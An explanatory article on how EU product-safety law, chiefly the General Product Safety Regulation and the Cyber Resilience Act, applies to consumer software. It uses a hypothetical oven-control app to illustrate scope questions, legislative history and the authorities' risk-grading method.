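# Software safety under EU consumer product rules: duties, standards, documentation and verification

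## How EU product-safety law works and why it now covers software

European product-safety law sets the conditions under which businesses may supply goods to people in the EU. The general law for consumer products other than food is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation or GPSR, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Product-safety law has historically dealt mostly with physical goods such as toys, heaters and cots. But the GPSR defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret this as including apps, chatbots and other software. The guidelines are advisory and have no legal force. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give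 a binding interpretation of the legislation, and some lawyers do not accept the Commission's reading for software supplied on its own.

A hypothetical firm has eight employees and one product, a phone app that remotely turns on a countertop oven made by another company. When a user taps a button, the command passes through a server that the firm rents, and the oven starts to heat. The app is free, carries the firm's name in the app stores and is updated every few weeks. The app cannot burn anyone by itself, but it can heat an oven that has a pizza box on top while nobody is home.

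### Two layers of law

EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, divides the rules for non-food products into two sets. One is harmonised legislation, which sets the same requirements across the EU for a particular kind of product or risk, such as machinery, protective equipment, toys or electrical goods. Many of these laws require the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets the EU requirements that apply to it. The laws resemble one another because they draw on a common template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the template supplies standard clauses on matters such as conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements.

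The GPSR is the other set of rules. According to its preamble, it is needed because legislators cannot write a separate law for every existing or future consumer product. It therefore serves as a safety net for what the specific laws do not cover. It has no CE mark of its own.

Article 2 of the GPSR determines how it applies alongside more specific EU laws, by risk as well as by product. Where no specific EU law covers a product's safety, as with furniture and gym equipment in the Commission's guidelines, the GPSR applies in full. Where a specific law does exist, the GPSR covers only the risks that law leaves out. The guidelines give the example of a low-voltage electrical device that can learn from its user. The Low Voltage Directive governs the device's electrical safety, and the GPSR covers the risks of that learning if the directive does not.

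| Part of the GPSR | Product with no specific EU safety law | Product under an EU harmonisation law |
|---|---|---|
| General safety requirement (Chapter II) | Applies | Applies only to risks that the other law leaves out |
| Core duties of manufacturers and other businesses, including the internal risk analysis (Chapter III, Section 1) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Information in online offers, accident reports (Chapter III, Section 2) | Applies | Applies unless the other law has its own rule for the same purpose |
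| Duties of online marketplaces (Chapter IV) | Applies | Applies unless the other law has its own rule for the same purpose |
| Safety Gate alert system (Chapter VI) | Applies | Applies |
| Recall notices and remedies for consumers (Chapter VIII) | Applies | Applies unless the other law has its own rule for the same purpose |

The second row is odd because the oven must be safe even against risks that the laws on electrical and radio equipment miss, but the GPSR does not require its maker to analyse those risks before sale. This exemption is unlikely to apply to the app firm. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation on the cybersecurity of connected hardware and software, is also harmonisation legislation, so under the general rule it would displace the GPSR's core duties for the products it covers. But Article 11 of the CRA restores those duties for risks outside the CRA, such as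 fire caused by an ordinary programming mistake, wherever no other harmonisation law sets safety requirements for the product.

### The general safety requirement

Under Article 5 of the GPSR, "economic operators shall place or make available on the market only safe products." The regulation defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risk that is compatible with its use and acceptable given a high level of consumer protection. The product must meet this test in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, for as long as people actually use it. Every product that fails the test is legally a dangerous product.

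A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an oven heating with nobody near it. Risk combines the probability that the hazard causes harm with the severity of that harm. A bug that starts the oven once in a million taps could still be an unacceptable risk, because a kitchen fire can kill.

Article 6 lists what an assessor has to consider, and several items fit software closely. One is the product's effect on other products that people will foreseeably use with it, which for the app means the oven. Another is the effect of "non-embedded items" that change or complete the way a product works, which for the oven means the app. So if the GPSR governs the risk on both sides, both companies have to examine the connection between the app and the oven. Where the nature of the product calls for it, the assessor also looks at protection against outside interference that could affect safety, including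 a lost connection, and at functions that learn or evolve.

Under Article 6(2), a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one is on sale or because its maker could have made it safer. In recital 22 of the preamble, the legislators add that safety should come first from the design, and that warnings and instructions should deal with whatever risk remains. A pop-up asking whether the oven is empty is a warning, so the better answer, if the two companies can agree to build it, is a design that allows a remote start only if someone pressed a button on the oven before leaving home.

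### Who owes the duty, and from what moment

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The app firm is the manufacturer of the app even if contractors wrote half the code. If a supermarket chain put its own brand on the same app, the chain would take on the manufacturer's duties under Article 13. Importers, who bring a product into the EU from outside, and distributors, who pass it along the supply chain, have lighter duties. A product may be sold only if a business established in the EU is responsible for certain compliance tasks, so a developer in Seoul or Toronto needs a responsible person in the EU.

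The decisive moment is when a product is placed on the market, meaning that a business first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free download counts, because no payment is required. Before that moment, the manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and draw up technical documentation, the file that describes the product and its safety. An online offer counts if the seller targets consumers in the EU. Language, currency, means of payment and delivery area all count as evidence of targeting, but it is not enough that people in the EU can open the website.

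Under the Commission's guidelines, the date of placing on the market must be determined separately for each unit of a product. This is easy for kettles, and a shop may keep selling those that were placed on the market before 13 December 2024 and complied with the old law. If each download of an app is a unit, this exception hardly helps the developer, because software has no old stock and users keep downloading new copies.

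### Broad law and detailed standards

The GPSR states the result a product must achieve and leaves the details, such as maximum temperatures, test procedures and rules about remote controls, to technical standards. The Commission can ask the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard for a type of product, and it then publishes a reference to the finished text in the Official Journal. Manufacturers do not have to use these standards, but those who do gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes their product is safe with respect to the risks the standard covers. A manufacturer who takes another route must show how it dealt with each risk.

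This division of labour goes back to the "New Approach" to EU regulation in the 1980s. It lets engineers revise a test method without waiting for Parliament to amend a statute. It also leaves gaps when standards come late, as they often do. Ashton reports that a 2025 Commission evaluation found slow delivery and a narrow range of participants, and that court judgments strengthening the legal status of harmonised standards have since made the delays worse.

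Software also fits the arrangement poorly because its safety is assessed differently. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union*, contrasts chemicals and cosmetics, which may undergo rigorous laboratory tests, with software, where assessment ranges from following standards, documentation and sound engineering practice to quality control and safety verification. A laboratory can measure how hot an oven door gets, but much of the evidence for the app will concern how the firm built and checked it.

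### Who enforces the rules

Each member state enforces the rules through market surveillance authorities it designates, which check products, demand documents and can order a business to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Member states may also fine businesses that breach their duties. Ruohonen notes that national enforcement makes product safety an exception, since the EU level mostly coordinates and passes on information, whereas specialised EU agencies play the main part in fields such as medicines and aviation. This information is shared through Safety Gate, which consists of an alert system connecting the authorities and the Commission, a public website, and the Safety Business Gateway, where companies report accidents and dangerous products.

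Safety Gate carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to Ashton. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the dangerous products, toys for 16% and electrical equipment for 11%. Authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and the Commission calls surveillance "insufficient" in its annual report on the single market. A small app developer could probably trade for years without being inspected. An authority is more likely to examine the developer's file after an accident or a consumer's complaint, so the file needs to exist before then.

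A planned European Product Act may change the rules. A draft from September 2026 would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). It mainly targets the large number of small parcels arriving from outside the EU, so it is hard to say how much it would affect a company that supplies only software.

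### From the 2001 Directive to the GPSR

The EU passed its first general consumer product safety law in 1992 and replaced it in 2001 with the General Product Safety Directive (2001/95/EC). Ruohonen shows that the main principles barely changed. Under both laws, producers had to supply only safe products, national authorities enforced the rules, and the Commission circulated warnings. The 2001 directive added duties for distributors and expanded the alert system, then called RAPEX. An attempt at reform in 2013 stalled.

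The 2001 Directive dated from a time when most goods left the factory in their final state, and it defined a product as "any product", which left room to argue about whether software was one. An oven controlled by a phone app can become less safe after its sale without anyone touching it, because the app's developer ships a faulty update, an intruder gets into the server, or the two companies' software no longer interprets a command such as "off" in the same way. Legislators addressed these concerns in recitals 24 to 26 of the GPSR, which cover connected items that influence how another item works, hacking, and software updates that substantially modify the original product. They asked for a new risk assessment where such an update affects safety, and for attention to these risks wherever no sectoral cybersecurity law applies. Online selling was the other main reason for reform.

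The idea of harm also widened. In 2021, Ruohonen could still describe EU product safety as leaving out social and psychological threats to health. The GPSR's preamble mentions the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 28 November 2022 and signed the text on 10 May 2023, according to European Sources Online. They chose a regulation so that the same rules would apply directly in every member state, whereas the 2001 Directive had depended on national laws to take effect.

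### Dates of application

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | The GPSR enters into force, with a transition period |
| 13 December 2024 | The GPSR applies and the 2001 Directive ends |
| 11 September 2026 | The CRA's reporting duties apply |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after this date |
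| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's main duties apply |

The app firm therefore already has duties under two of the three laws. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced reporting rules in September that require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Under Article 69 of the CRA, these rules also cover products that were on the market before the main duties begin, so they apply to an app from 2023.

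The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property, whereas the GPSR and the CRA govern what a business may sell and how it must look after what it sells. The directive's definition of a product explicitly includes software, so claimants don't have to argue that software counts as "any item". The 1985 liability directive continues to apply to claims over products that reached the market on or before 9 December 2026.

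## Deciding which rules apply to a piece of software

Under the GPSR, a software firm does have to ask whether its product counts as "any item", and that is only one of several points it must settle before it knows its duties. This order works well:

1. Do consumers use the software, or are they likely to?
2. Is it a product or a service?
3. Has a business placed it on the EU market?
4. Who is its manufacturer?
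5. Which more specific EU laws cover it?
6. Which risks do those laws leave to the GPSR?

Software that fails any of the first three tests is outside the GPSR. It may still be subject to the CRA, which covers software for businesses as well as for consumers.

### Consumers, products and services

Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the GPSR, covers items that are intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on General Product Safety* (2022), a working table of the negotiating texts, shows that the Commission had proposed a wider test, which required only that consumers "can" use the item. Parliament asked for "likely", which the final text uses.

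Writing "for professional use" on the store page does not determine whether consumer product rules apply. Suppose the oven-app firm writes a second app for restaurant kitchens. If anyone can download it and it also works with household ovens, home cooks will probably install it. In its guidelines, the European Commission makes the same point about building products that end up in DIY shops. An app that only works with a restaurant's contract and login is much more likely to fall outside the rules.

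The GPSR covers products that a business supplies while providing a service, but not services themselves. The Commission's guidelines give the examples of a rented bicycle, a gym machine that the customer operates and tattoo ink. The GPSR does not cover vehicles that a transport company operates for its passengers.

None of these examples is digital, so a software firm has to reason by analogy. A taxi ride and a video call with a therapist are both services, but the customer operates the app used to order the ride or make the call.

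It is harder to decide whether the GPSR covers cloud software, such as a chatbot that runs in a browser. The GPSR covers the gym machine even though it never leaves the gym, which suggests that software can be covered without being installed on the user's device. The guidelines also list chatbots as products without distinguishing between installed and browser-based ones. But they do not explain where a digital service begins, and the provider of a browser-based chatbot could call it a pure service because it installs nothing lasting on the user's phone. A provider of purely online software has a better argument for exclusion than the developer of an installed app.

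Where an installed app depends on a server, the firm should assess both together. The oven app cannot start the oven without its server, so the server's behaviour is part of how the app works. The CRA's definition of "product with digital elements" expressly includes remote data processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed, or is responsible for, the software that does the processing. The firm's own code on the rented server meets this test. A website that supports no product does not meet it, and software that exists only as an online service is generally outside the CRA. Larger cloud providers have cybersecurity duties under a separate law, the NIS2 Directive.

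### Does "any item" include standalone software?

Standalone software is software that a business supplies by itself, not as part of a device. According to *European Commission* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Cooley, lawyers generally accepted that the GPSR covered software embedded in a device if it could affect the device's safety, but they had not thought that it covered standalone software. During 2024 the Commission began to indicate otherwise in oral statements. That November it published a Q&A stating that the regulation applies to "physical or digital products too, including software". Cooley called this position controversial. The Commission kept to it in its guidelines a year later, adding that an item can be tangible, non-tangible or a mixture of both.

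The objectors start from the wording. The definition of a product doesn't mention software, and they argue that the legislators would have named it there if they had meant to include it, as they did in other provisions. Article 3 defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and mobile apps, and Article 15 requires businesses to be able to identify who supplied "any software embedded into the product". The CRA and the EU's medical-device law both name software in their central definitions.

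The Commission can answer that a safety-net law does not need to list the products it covers, and "any item" is about as broad as a definition can be. Article 6 also supports the Commission, because most of its "non-embedded items" seem to be apps and other external software. If an app is an item in Article 6, it should presumably be one in Article 3 too. A sceptic could reply that Article 6 only makes the app relevant to the safety of the oven, without making it a product in its own right.

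Industry also objected on practical grounds while the law was under negotiation. *No, standalone software isn't a "product"*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argued that an app is very unlikely to injure anyone or damage property, and asked how a developer was supposed to comply with rules on packaging, labelling and batch numbers.

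The argument about harm seems to me a weak reason to exclude software, since a product that presents no risk passes the safety test anyway. The Commission's guidelines also give an example of a physical risk, an update that overworks a device's processor until the device overheats. The complaint about labels is only partly right. Article 9 of the GPSR accepts any "other element" that identifies the product, so a version number should be enough. But the regulation defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting a product back from the consumer, and a consumer cannot send back an app. The legislators evidently had physical goods in mind when they wrote much of the text, but that does not prove they meant to cover only physical goods.

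### What the drafts show

The objectors' best evidence is the legislative history. The Commission proposed the words "any item" in June 2021. In January 2022 the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on Block 1 (chapters I, II and V)* (2022) changed them to "any tangible or non-tangible item". It also added a recital explaining that the definition should be broad enough to include software, even when businesses supply it as "stand-alone items".

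By July both additions had gone. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2022), which set out the member states' common position, restored the wording "any item". It also replaced the recital on software with a much weaker one, which encouraged the Commission to provide guidance because of the potential risk of "digital items".

The Council of the European Union's *4 column table* (2022), from September, shows that the recital on digital items came from the Council alone. Parliament added wording on software updates, but only for updates that change an existing product. In the October table, the Commission's proposal, Parliament's and the Council's positions, and the draft agreement all define a product as "any item" without naming software. The final regulation's recitals on scope do not mention standalone software or digital items either.

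The member states had explicit wording in front of them and removed it. One could reasonably read this as a decision to exclude standalone software, but the governments may instead have thought the wording unnecessary, or failed to agree and left the problem to the Commission. A deliberate exclusion also fits badly with the July text, which still used the word "items" for digital things and included another recital on how much money consumers should get back when a business recalls a digital product.

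The Disruptive Competition Project wrote that covering standalone software "goes far beyond the Commission's original proposal". That may have been a fair description of the proposal's purpose. However, the final law kept the proposal's key words, and the Commission, which drafted them, now interprets them as including software. Its later opinion is not evidence of what Parliament and the Council agreed.

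Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not settle whether the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) covers pure software. It applies the GPSR's core duties to products with digital elements, a term that includes pure software, but it does so only by setting aside the rule in Article 2 of the GPSR that would otherwise exclude those duties. Article 11 does not change the definition of "product" in Article 3 of the GPSR, and it would still have a purpose if the GPSR covered only connected hardware.

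When interpreting a law, the Court of Justice normally looks at its wording, context and purpose, and sometimes at its drafting history. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2021), it held that supplying a program electronically for a fee, with a perpetual licence, could be a "sale of goods" under the directive on commercial agents. That was a different law with a different purpose, so the judgment offers only limited support for the Commission's position.

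I think the wording supports the Commission and the drafting history supports the objectors, though neither is decisive. Only the Court can settle the point, which it could do if a company challenged a national authority's order and the national court referred the question. Until then, a developer who skips the risk analysis runs the risk that the authority, and eventually the Court, will reject the objectors' view.

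### Free and open-source software

Software offered free of charge is on the market if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, as with a game that earns money from advertising. For downloads, the countries where the developer makes the app available are the nearest equivalent to a seller's delivery area.

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. The GPSR has no special rule for it, so whether the GPSR applies depends on whether the supply is commercial. The criteria in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, are the regularity of supply, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities are in principle not commercial. A volunteer who posts the code of a meditation timer online is therefore probably outside the GPSR. If the volunteer later puts the timer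 in an app store and sells subscriptions, that is a commercial activity even though the code remains open.

Under the CRA's preamble, supplying open-source software is not commercial if the manufacturer makes no money from it, even if it accepts donations without seeking a profit. Charging for the software, or requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability, can make the supply commercial. The CRA places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use.

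A company that builds open-source code into its own app cannot pass its duties back to the volunteers who wrote the code. If the oven app uses an open-source library to schedule commands and the library confuses summer and winter time, the company is responsible when the oven starts an hour early.

### Developers, publishers and app stores

The manufacturer is usually easy to identify when one company writes an app and publishes it under its own name. Games are often more complicated. If a publisher commissions a game from a studio and markets it under the publisher's brand, the publisher is the manufacturer. A studio that sells the game under its own name is the manufacturer. When both names appear on the store page, the contract should state who prepares the safety file, but it cannot remove a legal duty.

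An app store can have several roles at once. Recital 46, in which the European Union's legislators discuss mixed business models, requires a separate answer for each product:

- A store that only connects consumers with other companies' products is a provider of an online marketplace.
- A store that distributes a product itself is also a distributor.
- A store that offers an app under its own brand is that app's manufacturer.

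Cooley understands the Commission to take a similar view of app stores, depending on how far they are involved in supplying the apps.

Whether a company is a marketplace or a distributor matters because distributors have to check more. A marketplace must obtain safety and traceability information from the trader before it lists a product, but it does not have to verify that the information is correct. It has no general duty to monitor listings, though it must act on authorities' orders. A distributor must verify that the product carries its identification, the manufacturer's contact details and any necessary safety instructions. It may not supply a product that it has reason to believe is unsafe, but it does not have to repeat the manufacturer's risk analysis.

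Free apps raise a further difficulty because the GPSR defines a marketplace as a service through which consumers conclude contracts "for the sale of products", and a free download is not obviously a sale. A store could therefore argue that it is not a marketplace for free apps. But a distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available, even free of charge. An authority might then argue that the store is the app's distributor because it delivers the app to the user's phone.

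### The specific laws

Most consumer apps connect to a device or network, so the CRA will cover them. Its requirements concern cybersecurity, including the effects of security incidents on users' health and safety. Other laws apply only to particular products, and a developer should check at least the following.

**Radio equipment.** The Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU) covers devices that communicate by radio, including ovens with Wi-Fi, and requires them to protect health and safety. Since August 2025 it has also required many internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data, and those that handle payments to protect against fraud. The firm's app has no radio, so it is not radio equipment. However, an oven maker that designs its product for control by phone must consider that use when it assesses the oven.

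The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It generally excludes household appliances such as ovens, which fall under the electrical and radio rules, but it covers products such as robotic lawnmowers. Software can itself be a "safety component" under the regulation if a business supplies it separately to perform a safety function. For example, a program that stops a mower when a child comes near could qualify, but an app that only shows the mower's battery level would not.

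**Toys.** The Toy Safety Directive, 2009/48/EC, covers products designed for play by children under 14 but excludes computer games and similar leisure software. A connected doll is a toy, so its maker must assess how the doll behaves when a child controls it with an app. Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 will replace the directive in August 2030.

Software is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745 if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. The intended purpose depends partly on the manufacturer's advertising. An app advertised as "ten quiet minutes before bed" is a well-being product, but the same app could become a medical device if the manufacturer advertises it as a treatment for insomnia.

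The AI Act may add duties for software with AI features.

### Which risks remain for the GPSR

Once the firm has a list of laws, it should compare them with the app's risks one at a time. The result depends mainly on whether any harmonisation law other than the CRA sets safety requirements for the product.

Usually, no more specific EU product safety law applies to an ordinary app. The CRA then covers cybersecurity risks, and Article 11 of the CRA applies the GPSR's core duties to the other safety risks. Suppose a connected oven turns on in an empty kitchen. The CRA covers the risk if an intruder got into the server and sent the command, while the GPSR covers it if a programmer mixed up two time zones. It makes sense to analyse both risks together, because the firm may not know in advance which will happen and the same safeguard on the oven could prevent both.

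The division is simpler until 11 December 2027 because the CRA's main product requirements do not yet apply. Until then, the GPSR also covers security weaknesses if they can affect a consumer's safety and no other law deals with them.

Article 11 of the CRA does not restore the GPSR's core duties for the oven itself, because the oven also has to meet the safety requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive.

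The CRA excludes medical devices. The medical-device regulation has its own rules on risk management, clinical evidence and software security, which leave little for the GPSR's general safety requirement to cover. The GPSR can still apply where the medical-device rules have no provision with the same aim, such as for consumer remedies after a recall.

### Four worked cases

The table follows the Commission's reading except in the last row, which shows what would change if the Court of Justice rejected that reading. The medical example is an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

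| | Oven app | Mobile game | Meditation app | Insulin app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For consumers? | Yes, households | Yes, including children | Yes | Yes, patients at home |
| Product or service? | Product, assessed together with its server | Product | Product, though a live class with a teacher is a service | Product |
| On the EU market? | Yes, as a free download from a business | Yes, free with advertising | Yes, by subscription | Yes, as a paid app |
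| Manufacturer | The firm named in the app store | The publisher, if it commissions the game and markets it under its own name | The company whose brand it carries | The company that markets it under its own name |
| Specific laws | CRA; radio rules cover the oven but not the app | CRA; toy rules exclude computer games | CRA; medical-device rules only if it has a medical purpose | Medical-device regulation; the CRA does not apply |
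| Risks left to the GPSR | A coding error starts the oven, or the app shows "off" while it is hot | Flashing images trigger a seizure, or a player walks into traffic | An exercise worsens anxiety, or a driver falls asleep to a recording | Only risks that the medical-device rules leave out |
| If standalone software is not an "item" | The app's own GPSR duties probably end, but the oven's maker must still consider the app | GPSR duties end; the CRA remains | GPSR duties end; the CRA remains | Little changes |

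These answers can change without anyone rewriting the code. If the oven's maker starts offering the app under its own brand, it takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the game studio adds a plush dragon that reacts to the game, the dragon is a toy. If the meditation app's company adds "clinically proven to treat depression" to the store page, it may be selling a medical device without the assessment the law requires.

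## Analysing the risks before release

Article 9(2) of the GPSR requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis, but the European Union did not prescribe a method. The European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation*, a non-binding set of answers to common questions, states that manufacturers may choose their own method and should document every risk they identify, whatever its level. The regulation itself is a little less strict, requiring an analysis of possible risks in the technical file only "where appropriate".

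A workable analysis has six steps:

1. Describe the product, its users, and how people will use and misuse it.
2. List the hazards.
3. Write at least one injury scenario for each hazard.
4. Estimate how likely each scenario is and how severe the injury would be.
5. Reduce the risk, starting with the design.
6. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The risk analysis should start while the design is still easy to change. If the oven-app firm first considers the risk of fire in the week before release, it will probably only have time to add a warning.

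### What Article 6 means for software

The legislators wrote Article 6 for every kind of consumer product, so a developer has to translate it.

| Article 6(1) | What to look at in software | Example from the oven app |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Characteristics, including instructions | Functions, default settings, third-party code, set-up and maintenance | The app reuses the last temperature, which was 250 °C |
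| (b) Effect on other products | Commands, data and workload sent to devices | A tap heats the oven |
| (c) Effect of other products on this one | Operating systems, voice assistants, other companies' updates | The phone's battery saver closes the app before it sends "off" |
| (d) Presentation, labels and warnings | Store page, age rating, status screens, alerts | The store page shows an empty house and a hot oven |
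| (e) Categories of consumers | Children, older people, people with disabilities, differences between women and men | A colour-blind user cannot tell the red "on" icon from the green "off" icon |
| (f) Appearance | Designs that attract children or suggest the wrong use | A dancing cartoon pizza makes the start button look like a game |
| (g) Cybersecurity that affects safety | Intruders and lost connections | A stranger with a stolen password starts the oven |
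| (h) Evolving, learning and predictive functions | Behaviour that changes after release | The app learns when the household eats and preheats the oven unasked |

Points (b) and (c) usually take the most work. The Commission's example of an update that overheats a device belongs under (b). So does software with no connected appliance that causes the same problem, such as a game that runs an old phone's processor at full load for an hour. To cover both points, a developer can list every product that exchanges messages with the software and ask separately what happens if a message arrives late, twice, in the wrong order or never, since an "on" command that arrives four hours late is a different hazard from one that never arrives.

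Instructions are part of the product under point (a), so a bad instruction can make a product unsafe. A help page that tells users to restart the oven remotely after an error could cause the accident by itself. For point (d), the firm has to read its advertising as a customer would. If it shows people starting dinner from the office, the firm can hardly treat unattended heating as misuse.

Point (e) needs care because the person who gets hurt is often not the user. For example, a father on a train may start his oven by phone while his two-year-old is at home and can touch the door. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (European Commission, 2019) contains risk assessment guidelines for national authorities under the old directive, which count people near a product as consumers too. According to these guidelines, a child who touches a hot surface may notice the heat only after about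 eight seconds. The guidelines also state that assessors should not consider only the most vulnerable people, because a less severe accident can be the greater risk if it is much more likely to happen to an ordinary adult.

The part of point (f) about products that appeal to children matters a great deal on a shared tablet, but the part about products that look like food hardly matters for software. Point (g) covers security problems only where they can affect safety, so the theft of a user's recipes would not count. A dropped connection can be a safety problem even without an attacker. Learning functions under point (h) need their own methods of analysis, as do risks to mental health, which the European Commission's guidelines treat as safety risks.

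### From use to hazards

The oven-app firm first sets the scope of its assessment, which covers the app, its code on the rented server and the connection to the oven. It then describes normal use, in which a parent puts a lasagne in the oven at eight in the morning and starts the oven from work at five. By then the lasagne has spent nine hours at room temperature, a hazard that a team thinking about fire might miss.

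Foreseeable misuse includes things that the instructions forbid. People store baking trays and cardboard boxes in and on ovens. Children play with their parents' phones. People sell old phones without logging out of the app, and couples share an account, each assuming that the other is at home. Reviews of competing apps and messages to customer support are good sources of examples. The 2019 guidelines say it can be hard to distinguish foreseeable use from far-fetched use, but including a far-fetched scenario does little harm because its low probability keeps its risk grade low.

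Most hazards in the 2019 guidelines are physical: sharp edges, hot surfaces, toxic gas. Software has none of these. However, one group, called "product operating hazards", fits it well:

- **Unexpected start.** The server restarts after a fault and repeats a command from the previous evening.
- **Inadvertent activation.** A phone in a pocket registers a tap.
- **Failure to stop.** The user taps "off" in a tunnel, and the command never leaves the phone.
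- **Inability to stop.** The server is down, and nobody is near the oven.
- **Insufficient warning signals.** The app shows "off" while the oven is hot.

A product can also create a risk by failing to protect people. The guidelines give the example of a reflective jacket that reflects too little light, while the driver wearing it believes that other drivers can see it. A "safe to touch" icon in the oven app could mislead people in the same way.

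### Writing an injury scenario

An assessor cannot estimate the probability of "unexpected start" until someone has described how it leads to an injury. National authorities follow this order under Annex II to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173*, which has applied since 13 December 2024 and sets out how they must grade risks for Safety Gate. The regulation does not bind manufacturers, but they have good reason to know the method because an authority will normally apply it to their product when deciding whether to send an alert.

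A scenario has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this leads to an accident, and the accident harms someone. The authority assigns each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. It may divide the scenario into as many as five steps, but it must keep to the shortest path to the harm. This prevents an assessor from making any risk look tiny by adding "unlikely" steps.

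The 2019 guidelines, on which the regulation builds, illustrate the calculation with a hammer whose head is too weak. They multiply the probabilities that the hammer's head breaks during the hammer's life (1 in 10), that a piece hits the user (1 in 10), that it hits the user's head (1 in 3) and that it hits an eye (1 in 20), which gives 1 in 6,000. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A software team has to follow the same rule and estimate how often something flammable is near the oven when it starts unexpectedly, which may differ from how often something is there on an average day.

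### How authorities grade a risk

The regulation has four levels of severity. The burn examples in the last column come from the 2019 guidelines.

| Level | Harm | Burn example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | First aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely | Second-degree burn on less than 6% of the body |
| 2, moderate | The person may visit a hospital but normally does not stay, and recovers within six months | Second-degree burn on 6–15% of the body |
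| 3, severe | The person normally stays in hospital, and the effects last more than six months or permanently | Third-degree burn on up to 35% of the body |
| 4, life-threatening | The harm is or could be fatal, affects reproduction, or causes more than about 10% disability | Second- or third-degree burn on more than 35% of the body |

The guidelines place a triggered epileptic seizure at level 3, which matters for a game with flashing images.

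The authority combines the severity with the probability that the scenario happens during the product's foreseeable lifetime:

| Probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 or more (very frequent) | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 (frequent) | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 (common) | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
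| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 (occasional) | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 (unlikely) | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 (unusual) | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 (rare) | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or less (extremely rare) | Low | Low | Low | Low |

When a product has several possible accident scenarios, its overall risk grade is the highest grade given to any of them. Authorities do not add the grades together, because an assessor could then make any product look dangerous by listing enough scenarios.

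They can also skip the calculation, because the regulation presumes a serious risk in several cases. These include products that a company has voluntarily recalled and products linked to "probable" harm at level 3 or 4 that consumers cannot reasonably be expected to prevent. A family asleep upstairs cannot take precautions against an oven that starts by itself. The app firm could argue that a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm is not "probable", but it should not rely on winning that argument.

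### The oven app worked through

Suppose the firm makes three estimates, invented here for illustration. Over the product's life, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a software fault starts the oven while it is unattended. If that happens, there is a 1 in 20 chance that something flammable is there, and the firm assumes that it will catch fire. A fire has a 1 in 10 chance of injuring someone.

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

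This falls in the "unusual" band. The risk is high if the injury is life-threatening, medium if it is severe, and low if it is moderate or minor.

The firm then changes each estimate tenfold in each direction. The chance of an unattended start becomes 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, the chance of something flammable being there becomes 1 in 2 or 1 in 200, and injury becomes either certain or a 1 in 100 chance. Because the three probabilities are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold.

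| Change | Probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates ten times higher | 1 in 200 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| One estimate ten times higher | 1 in 2,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Original estimates | 1 in 20,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| One estimate ten times lower | 1 in 200,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Two estimates ten times lower | 1 in 2,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

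For a life-threatening injury, every tenfold error near the original estimate moves the grade by one level. The grade is more stable in an example from the 2019 guidelines, a decorative candle containing seeds that can catch fire. Its risk remains serious even if the assessor assumes that one step in the injury scenario is fifty times less likely. If a grade changes easily, the guidelines suggest using the higher grade. On that advice, the firm should treat the oven fire as a serious risk until it has changed the design or found better evidence.

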